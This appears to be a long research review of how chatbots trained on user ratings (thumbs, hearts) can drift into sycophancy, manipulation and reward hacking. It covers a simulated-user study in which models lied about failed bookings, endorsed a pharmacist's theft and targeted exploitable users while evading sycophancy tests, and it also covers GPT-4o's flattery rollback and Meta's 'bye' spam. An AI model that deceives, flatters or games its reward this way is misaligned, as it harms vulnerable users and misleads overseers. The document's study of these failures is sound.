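If an agent counts silence as zero, it's unclear what it should do next. Zero is better than −1, so perhaps it should repeat the action, but another action might have earned +1. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing*, argue that the right choice depends on the trainer's habits. In their first two studies, people taught a virtual dog to chase rats, and the researchers sorted the training sessions by how often people responded to correct actions and to mistakes:

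| | Punished most mistakes | Punished few mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded most correct actions | 93 | 125 |
| Rewarded few correct actions | 6 | 3 |

In the largest group, silence usually meant the dog had made a mistake. But the pattern depended on who was training. The researchers had recruited some participants from dog-training communities, where rewarding without punishing is common. In a third study, paid workers could earn a bonus if the agent learned well, and they gave both rewards and punishments frequently in about 86% of sessions.

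Most chatbot users would belong in the smallest group, because they rarely respond to anything. One user's silence therefore says almost nothing about one reply. The trouble comes when a developer adds up many replies and satisfied users are more likely to press a button after some kinds of reply than after others. In this invented example, dissatisfied users never press thumbs-up:

| | Reply A | Reply B |
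|---|---|---|
| Users who are satisfied | 80% | 60% |
| Satisfied users who press thumbs-up | 1% | 3% |
| All users who press thumbs-up | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Silent users who are satisfied | 79.8% | 59.3% |

Reply A might be a correct tax calculation and reply B a charming poem. A satisfies more people, but B gets more than twice as many thumbs-up. A reward model that counts a missing rating as a failure would learn to score B higher, and more data would only increase its confidence in that ranking.

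To test this, a developer could ask a random sample of users, including silent ones, whether a reply satisfied them. If satisfied users press the button equally often after every kind of reply, the problem disappears. If 2% of them pressed it after either reply, A would get presses from 1.6% of all users and B from 1.2%, which is the right order. However, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that asking for direct feedback can be disruptive. The people who answer may also be unrepresentative.

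### Old ratings go stale

People judged MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog against what they had come to expect from it. If chatbot users judge replies the same way, the meaning of a thumbs-up changes as the model improves.

Suppose a user expects replies worth 5 and gives a thumbs-up to one worth 6. A year later the model usually writes replies worth 8, and the same user gives a thumbs-down to another reply worth 6. If the developer trains on both years' ratings, the training data will contain opposite labels for two equally good replies.

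Knox and Stone suggest giving recent presses more weight in TAMER for a similar reason. The usual correction for old chatbot data addresses a different problem. One version, which Kreutzer and colleagues describe, minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the rating of a stored reply, between 0 and 1, and $\mu$ is the older model that wrote it. Dividing by $\mu$ gives more weight to replies that the older model seldom wrote. If the older model wrote one reply with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.1, the second gets four times the weight. This corrects for which replies people saw, but not for what they expected when they rated those replies.

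A direct test would give one random group of users a weaker model for a few weeks and another group a stronger one, then have both groups rate the same stored replies. Showing that an old reward model does badly on new data isn't enough, because that can have other causes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one reward model's accuracy was 72.5% on the latest data it had trained on but only 56% to 58% on later batches. The conversations had probably changed. That model learned from annotators' comparisons, which should depend less on expectations because the same person judges both replies.

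The effect may also be weaker in chatbots than in the dog experiment. The dog walked the same short route each time, while a chatbot answers different questions, so users may never form a clear idea of its usual quality. Some standards, such as whether a date is correct, also don't depend on expectations.

### A press may concern something else

Sophie's teachers sometimes rewarded her for an action they hoped she would take next, and Cobot's users rewarded it for functions that weren't part of the training. A chatbot user might similarly give the final answer a thumbs-up because a good question three turns earlier led to it. If the developer credits only the final answer, the model gets no reward for asking the question. Nie and colleagues later saw this at Meta, where users often skipped clarifying replies and reacted to the concrete answer.

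TAMER's method of spreading each button press over recent actions won't help with chatbot ratings, because a chatbot's reply stays on the screen and has its own button. But the developer doesn't know whether the user was judging the reply, the whole conversation or the product.

A developer could test this by varying an early reply at random, keeping the later answer as similar as possible, and checking whether ratings of the later answer change. Because users press the rating buttons so rarely, the experiment would have to be very large. Reliably detecting a rise in the thumbs-up rate from 0.6% to 0.7% would take roughly 100,000 conversations in each group.

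The problem should be small when a conversation has one question and one answer, and larger in long conversations, where more earlier replies could have earned the praise.

### Summed rewards favor longer conversations

In two earlier experiments, 45 of Knox and Stone's 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward. Eight of them had Tetris agents that couldn't clear even ten lines per game.

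Knox and Stone tested what generous rewards do to a far-sighted agent. They took reward models learned from 19 Mountain Car trainers and used each to train a new agent. When future rewards counted fully ($\gamma = 1$), all 19 agents ended with the worst possible performance, and 18 did at $\gamma = 0.99$. They watched five of the agents trained with $\gamma = 1$, and all five were going in circles.

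In a chatbot, the equivalent of reaching the goal is that the user gets what they came for and leaves. A model that learned to maximize reward over whole conversations could therefore learn to delay that moment. Suppose that one conversation takes two turns and earns 0.5 per turn, while another takes six turns and earns 0.3 per turn:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Two turns at 0.5 | Six turns at 0.3 |
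|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the immediate reply counts) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| 1 (plain sum) | 1.00 | 1.80 |

The longer conversation wins once $\gamma$ is above about 0.68, even though each of its replies is worse.

The result also depends on which reward level the developer treats as zero. Kreutzer and colleagues describe subtracting the average reward, so that below-average outputs get negative rewards. If the average in this example is 0.4, the short conversation totals 0.2 and the long one −0.6, so the short one scores higher even when the rewards are simply added up. If thumbs-up counts as 1 and everything else as 0, an extra turn can never lower the total.

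Most methods used on language models so far score one reply at a time, so this expectation mostly doesn't apply to them. Scoring single replies could even shorten conversations if users save their praise for the end. Han and colleagues found signs of this, since their model said "bye" more often and asked fewer follow-up questions.

A developer could isolate the effect of summing rewards by training two copies of a model on the same ratings, one to maximize the reward for each reply and the other to maximize the total for the conversation. If the reward-button findings apply to chatbots, the second copy should produce longer conversations without satisfying more users. They may not apply, because a bored user can leave, while the person training a circling robot has to wait for it.

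Trainers could also adapt to the agent. When Knox and Stone had people train far-sighted agents directly, with a $\gamma$ of 0.99 or 1, most gave more punishment than reward. One trainer, whose agent had a $\gamma$ of 0.9, said that only the punishment key seemed to work. Chatbot users who never see a rating take effect can't learn which ratings work.

### Raters give less feedback over time

If chatbot users stop giving ratings once they are satisfied, as Cobot's most active users seem to have done, a growing share of the ratings will come from newcomers and from people surprised or annoyed by a reply.

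Loftin and colleagues describe an experiment by Knox and others that gives some reason to doubt that trainers stop giving feedback only because they are tired. After a trainer's feedback had declined, making the agent commit mistakes could increase it again. Fatigue probably would not explain this, but the increase makes sense if trainers had stopped because the agent was doing well and the mistakes gave them a new reason to respond.

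A developer could follow people who joined in the same month and count their button presses per reply. The product's overall rate isn't informative, because it can stay level if new users keep arriving. The developer could then give half of the group a noticeably different model. If users had been giving less feedback because they knew what to expect, that half should start giving more again, at least briefly.

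Chatbot ratings may be too sparse for a decline to matter much, since the average Cider Chat user pressed less than once in total.

### People use ratings to communicate

Many trainers used the reward button to tell the agent what to do. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built two algorithms that treat feedback as instruction. In user studies, both learned a simple task faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a number.

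Assigning numbers to feedback is particularly hard when there are several ways to approve. Loftin and colleagues ask whether, if "ok" counts as +1, "good" should count as +3 or +17. Chat apps have the same difficulty with hearts and thumbs, and no choice of numbers would separate the different meanings each can have. A heart might mean that an answer was excellent, or just "thank you" or "goodbye". A thumbs-down might mean that the answer was false, that it was too long, or that the user dislikes the app's new price.

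If ratings are messages, people should rate differently when they think someone will act on them. A developer could test this by telling a random half of users that the model learns from their ratings and showing them an example of a change. Sophie's teachers gave more feedback once they saw that it worked, so the informed half should rate more often, and should use the buttons more to correct the model and less to be polite.

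This expectation is the least likely to carry over to chatbots. Sophie's teachers could communicate only through rewards, while a chatbot user who wants a shorter answer can type "shorter". Users may therefore give their instructions in messages and use the buttons mostly to show how they feel.

Users' messages can't easily replace ratings. Liu and colleagues trained models using what users said in their feedback and whether it was positive or negative. This helped on a benchmark's short, human-written questions, but not on longer and more complex ones. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues used signals such as the length and sentiment of users' later messages. Human judges found improvements over the baseline, but some signals also made undesirable replies more common.

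### Did the early work foresee an agent that persuades its rater?

Early researchers knew that an agent could affect its trainer. Its mistakes could prompt the trainer to resume giving feedback, and far-sighted agents received more punishment. But these agents changed how people gave feedback, not what people believed was good behavior, and none learned to change the feedback in order to earn reward.

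The theories also barely account for persuasion. MacGlashan and colleagues assume that the trainer has a target policy and is trying to teach it. In Loftin and colleagues' model, a trainer can misjudge an action, but is equally likely to misjudge any action. With a 10% chance of error, people would still approve 90% of right answers and only 10% of wrong ones.

A chatbot can change its chances of a good rating because the reply that users rate can also persuade them to approve it. Suppose 70% of users believe a confident, flattering wrong answer, while 60% believe a plain correct one. If users who believe an answer are equally likely to press thumbs-up in both cases, training will favor the wrong answer.

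Cobot came closest to this situation. It used language, and its discount factor of 0.7 meant that winning people over could have earned it later rewards. But it could only choose among nine actions and couldn't compose an argument of its own.

The circling agents were reward hacking, meaning that they raised the measured reward without doing what it was supposed to measure. The early work was therefore a good warning about reward hacking in general, but it gave hardly any warning about sycophancy, in which a model flatters or agrees with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Unlike a trainer who could see a robot going in circles, a user may not know that a medical answer is wrong.

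People don't have to be better than an agent to train it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes game-playing agents that learned from human feedback and outperformed their trainers. In a video game, though, the trainer can see whether the agent is winning. A chatbot user who can't check an answer is easier to persuade. Ignoring future rewards, the standard remedy for circling, removes the reason to prolong a conversation, but it doesn't stop a model from flattering or misleading someone within a single reply.

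## November 2024 to May 2025: simulated users and the GPT-4o update

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to lie and to encourage harmful habits. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that was trained partly on the same kind of ratings from real users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people.

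### Repeated rounds of KTO

Williams and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They repeated the following round until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The current model talks to simulated users.
2. Another language model plays the part of each user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of the conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs-up, and the sixteenth with the lowest ratings count as thumbs-down. The researchers discard the rest.
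4. KTO trains the model on the replies in those conversations, and the next round begins with the new model.

In a batch of 160 conversations, ten would get a thumbs-up and ten a thumbs-down. Each rating is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the rater gives each one. For example, if the rater gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the rating is 7.4. The researchers used this indirect method because language models were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally, as real users do.

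The labels depend on how the model has been behaving. A reply rated 7 could get a thumbs-up in the first round and a thumbs-down in the last, when most replies might score 9. But each round uses only fresh ratings, so the study doesn't test what happens when old ratings become outdated. It also can't test the expectations about silence and declining feedback, because simulated users rate every reply throughout the study.

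### Four kinds of conversation

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | Situations | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 76,800 | Support for a harmful habit or urge | To encourage it |
| Booking | 12,800 | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To lie about it, or steer the user away from booking |
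| Advice | 25,600 | Having enjoyed a harmful activity | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | 12,800 | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree with even extreme views |

Llama 3 behaved well at first, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever, described the theft as borrowing, and suggested watching the inventory closely so that nobody would notice.

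In the booking conversations, the tool always failed, and the user couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to cast doubt on the trip. Its instructions made these tactics easy to discover by stating that users would not know about an error unless the model mentioned it. The rater's instructions added that the user doesn't like errors. Kongsilp's simulated customers made similar mistakes, but in this case the model learned to cause them.

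In the advice conversations, a user asks whether to try something like smoking or gambling and may then do it. Users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Training credits the original advice with those later ratings, because a conversation's score covers both turns. The later ratings are an example of a press that concerns something other than the reply, one of the six expectations from the reward-button research. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic, since harmful actions don't reliably make people happier.

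The study provides little evidence on whether adding up rewards makes conversations longer. Its main experiments used conversations of one or two turns. The researchers also tried up to ten turns, but training was so unstable that harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with the shorter conversations.

KTO's loss doesn't seem to be the cause of the harmful behavior. A method that imitated the highest-rated conversations produced similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Training with KTO also made three of Google's Gemma 2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

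### When only 2% of users are exploitable

In the first experiments, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. This is least realistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore added a second group of therapy users who rewarded good advice. An exploitable user with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to approve of overspending, while a user in the second group wanted it to say no. The model saw notes about each user before replying, and the notes on exploitable users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

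Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while treating everyone else appropriately.

The model also learned to target exploitable users when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up tests where half the users were exploitable, the only difference between the groups was a favorite color, red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the red group even faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible. In another test, the opening situations were identical, so the model could identify exploitable users only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% with the others.

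The way the researchers assigned thumbs may have strengthened the 2% result. By their description, the algorithm gives a thumbs-up to the top 6.25% of all conversations. If the exploitable 2% of users gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of the thumbs-up. They would supply far fewer in a product where everyone pressed the button equally often, and the study doesn't show whether that would be enough to produce the same result.

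A developer could easily miss such behavior. The researchers gave the trained models two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language, and the scores often hardly changed. The therapy model trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference from the original model. These tests don't include the cues that trigger the behavior.

The researchers also tested a model trained with users of whom 10% were exploitable, having it write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one deliberately extreme case, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, yet 19 of 20 replies recommended it. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone. But having the model reason first gave these users almost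 no protection.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing in safety data. They took preference pairs from two public datasets and split them into desirable and undesirable replies, as in the original KTO experiments. Even when these replies made up 75% of the training data, harmful behavior in the therapy conversations didn't fall by much. But the models looked safer on the public tests, so the safety data could give a developer false confidence.

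They then had another model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this veto:

- a general question about whether the replies were harmful
- a long list of principles to check the replies against
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the general question again, with vetoed replies used as thumbs-down examples instead of being discarded

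Vetoes often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the model stopped falsely telling users that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk them out of booking instead. The veto model often missed this subtler behavior, although its input showed the failed bookings and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

In the therapy and politics conversations, the veto model identified most of the harmful replies. The trained models still learned to produce such replies from the borderline cases that remained after filtering.

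### Simulated users and real ones

No real people gave ratings in this study, and the simulated raters' instructions largely determined what they would reward. For example, a rater told that the user wants approval for overspending will reward approval. The therapy and politics results show the effect of training on such ratings, but not how often people give them.

Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how common it is. They think a minority of real users might give such feedback, and the 2% result suggests that a minority is enough for manipulation to emerge. Users may enjoy having their views confirmed, rate a reply before its consequences appear, or fail to see what the chatbot has done. A few may want to make the chatbot worse. Williams and colleagues add that a test with real users would be expensive and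 might be unethical. They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found that training on annotators' feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

This is a good answer to the claim that the results are irrelevant, but it leaves open how large the risk is. Later research supports the assumption that people like agreement. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science* with 2,405 participants, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky. Participants consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots, although a single conversation with one made people up to 28% less willing to apologize or resolve a conflict. But a preference for chatbots that take your side in an argument is weak evidence that people would reward one that helps them steal.

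Real ratings are also much scarcer than simulated ones. If users rate 0.6% of replies, as on Cider Chat, and 2% of users are exploitable, a million replies would bring in only about 120 ratings from exploitable users. A small company might never collect enough for a model to learn from. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so OpenAI could collect that many quickly.

### OpenAI adds thumbs to GPT-4o's rewards

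OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included other changes, such as attempts to make better use of memory and fresher data.

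The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had likely amplified the shift. Memory made the effects worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly.

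Two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. A third signal, for some unrelated quality, scores them equally.

| Change | Weights: primary, thumbs, third | Honest reply's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Add thumbs | 60%, 40%, 0% | 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04 |
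| Add the third signal | 80%, 0%, 20% | 0.32 |
| Add both | 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04 |

Training still favors the honest reply after either change alone, but the two changes together make it favor the flattering one, even though the third signal is unrelated to flattery.

Outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI published neither the actual weights of its reward signals nor an ablation (a repeat of the training with one change left out). OpenAI also didn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward, so the episode isn't evidence for or against KTO or any other particular method.

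### Good test results and a bad feeling

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations and an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI reports that both looked good. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured it. The company released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

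The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going.

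The A/B test was badly suited to catching the model's flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and how much people used the product. If flattery earns thumbs-up in training, it will probably earn them in the test too. Comparing replies didn't solve this, since users apparently preferred the flattering model there as well.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention one who jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

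In its first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This fits the expectation that ratings go stale as people get used to an agent. People may tire of praise, just as Cobot's users tired of its jokes. Thumbs ratings also leave out people who disliked the flattery but never pressed a button, which is the problem of silence. OpenAI released no data that could test either explanation.

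A model might learn HH's tendency to prolong conversations from rewards added up over a whole conversation, but OpenAI hasn't said that it trained HH this way. Choosing between finished versions partly by how often people return could have a similar effect, because it favors whichever version people find hardest to stop using.

### How much were the thumbs to blame?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI concluded, more firmly than the company did in public, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain the March version's sycophancy.

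The reward may not have been new. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee and a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) both read OpenAI's second post as describing the first use of thumbs data as a reward. Willison was surprised because OpenAI had been collecting the data for years. But OpenAI's first post describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down as part of how it normally teaches its models. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data differently, for example to choose training examples, but the company hasn't explained this.

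Comparisons may have contributed too. According to a Wall Street Journal report that ziyunli excerpted in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. Some employees warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe. Early versions trained heavily on these choices were popular with users but improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

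The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but there is no good evidence that they were the main cause. A user who enjoys flattery can reward it by giving a thumbs-up or by choosing the more flattering of two replies, so switching from ratings to comparisons would not remove the problem.

GPT-4o's flattery also differed from the behavior in the simulations because it was obvious to many users, which is partly why OpenAI acted so quickly. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o learned to single out vulnerable people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT kept agreeing excessively with some users through the summer, long after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. These cases make it more important to test for targeted behavior, but they don't show that thumbs ratings caused such behavior.

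### What OpenAI has said since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give its expert testers' impressions more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI had already promised in its first post to change how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

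OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company had "changed how we use feedback", but gave no details. OpenAI was also working on better ways to measure whether ChatGPT is useful over the long term, not just whether people like an answer in the moment. It still tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. This measure wouldn't have caught the April problem, since people in the A/B test came back more often to the flattering version.

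Users' preferences kept influencing the product. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and some people found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The newer models let people choose a friendlier tone, so at least a user can ask for warmth without OpenAI having to train the model to be warmer with everyone.

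By October 2026, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports the company's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Independent researchers have found that later models are less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs. OpenAI does not say in any of these statements whether it still uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, or how much weight they have.

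## 2025 to 2026: Meta trains on emoji reactions

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in how strongly training rewarded them for getting hearts from users, then tested all three on the public. Meta published the weight of this reward and how the chatbot behaved without it, neither of which OpenAI ever published for GPT-4o's thumbs reward. Another Meta team, which builds chatbots that play characters, tried similar signals and decided against training on them directly.

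### How hearts became a reward

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to react with an emoji. Han and colleagues used the heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About one message in a thousand gets one.

Meta's researchers built a dataset of a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They labeled a reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 otherwise. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 replies with hearts, so they raised the share of such replies to 10%. They then trained a small Llama 3 model to predict the probability that a reply would receive a heart, and called the prediction P[Love].

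Raising the share of replies with a heart in the dataset inflates the model's predictions but keeps their order, which is enough to pick the best of several replies. The odds of a heart are 1 to 999 in the product and 1 to 9 in the dataset, or 111 times higher. The model therefore predicts 10% for a reply with a true chance of 0.1%, and 18% for one with a true chance of 0.2%.

The zeros are a bigger problem, because a zero nearly always means that the user did nothing. A correct tax calculation gets the same label as a wrong one if neither user reacts. Missing reactions should mislead a reward model in cases like this, because hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and expected it to improve only tone and style.

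P[Love] also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering the data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward.

Han and colleagues also checked whether a model trained on single labels could rank two replies to the same prompt. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one reply from each pair and labelled it 1 or 0. The resulting reward model was only 3% less accurate than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. But these labels, like those in the KTO experiments, came from people who had seen both replies.

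### Does a heart mean that the user is satisfied?

The team chose hearts partly because heart reactions correlated with retention. They compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were active 8 to 14 days later. Users whose heart ratio was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up ratio went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds.

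These differences are small. If 40% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds means 41.9% stay. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but someone who likes Meta AI from the start will probably both send hearts and come back. The result therefore doesn't show that a model that gets more hearts from the same people will keep more of them.

The evidence that P[Love] predicts hearts is stronger. Ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, answered the same 10,000 prompts. Their average P[Love] scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests. But with only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99 even if the versions were independent, and successive versions of one product aren't really independent. Han and colleagues warn that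 other signals, especially long-term ones such as retention, can be much harder to predict.

They also tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. P[Love] could evidently still predict hearts by then, but the team doesn't report how much time had passed.

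### A 28% rise in hearts

For the main experiment, Han and colleagues started from Llama 3 70B and used three rewards, each with its own set of prompts. Two came from separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, both trained on annotators' comparisons, and the third was P[Love]. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Training ran for about 10,000 steps.

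| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

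In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. Per million prompts, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The aggressive version's increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's increase has a confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%, which is too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. A few enthusiastic users can send many of the hearts, just as User M gave many of Cobot's rewards.

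The main result is an increase in heart reactions, which the model was trained to get. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly with retention in mind, but they don't report whether people in the test came back more often.

P[Love] stayed fairly accurate under training. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and both figures were within the margins of error of the real increases in Love reactions.

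The loss of helpfulness is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues put it at 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Differences between scores are more informative. A gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. The warmer tone therefore came with a noticeable loss of helpfulness in the aggressive version and a small one in the moderate version.

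Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions, but tripling the weight on hearts didn't raise them further. Without knowing the number of test prompts, it's hard to tell how much of the rise was noise.

### "Bye! Sending Love!"

Training on hearts made the chatbot sound more cheerful and use more exclamation marks, but the length of its replies hardly changed. Among the chatbot's most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

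The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. People often send a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The heart may have been for an answer several turns earlier, or it may just have been the user's own goodbye, but the reward model treated it as a rating of the chatbot's farewell. This supports two expectations from the reward-button research: that a press may concern something other than the message it is attached to, and that people use ratings to communicate.

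The aggressive version said goodbye to users who weren't ending the conversation. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it said goodbye each time. Some of this repetition may have occurred because language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns. Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's character chatbots, removed all emojis from the text their reward model saw, but the chatbot's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

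Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% increase. If the extra goodbyes received hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the total by about 2%. The friendlier tone probably caused most of the increase.

The moderate version's replies included "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline's, and replies from both versions trained on hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues are therefore generous in describing the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking. They suggest optimizing for hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, which should allow a farewell at the end of a conversation and discourage one at the beginning.

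### Why the character team kept thumbs out of reinforcement learning

*CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of a model for characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, which Meta measured by breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them, among those who used them at all).

The team trained models to predict five signals: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues concluded that such models were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

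- **Delayed feedback.** Users often leave clarifying questions unrated, so the reward model prefers wordy answers.
- **Thumbs at the end.** Users tend to press thumbs-up as a conversation closes, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the reward model favors flattery. The team connects this with ChatGPT's sycophancy.
- **Different base rates.** The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The reward model can identify the use instead of judging the reply.
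- **Earlier turns.** The reward model pays too much attention to whether the user already seemed happy.

A reward model can do better than chance just by learning which kinds of chat get more likes. Suppose users like 90 of 100 replies in romantic role-play and 50 of 100 replies with images. A model could ignore what the replies say and give every role-play reply one score and every image reply a lower one. Given a random liked reply and a random disliked one, it would rank them correctly about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. Some of P[Love]'s 85% may have come simply from recognizing companionship chats.

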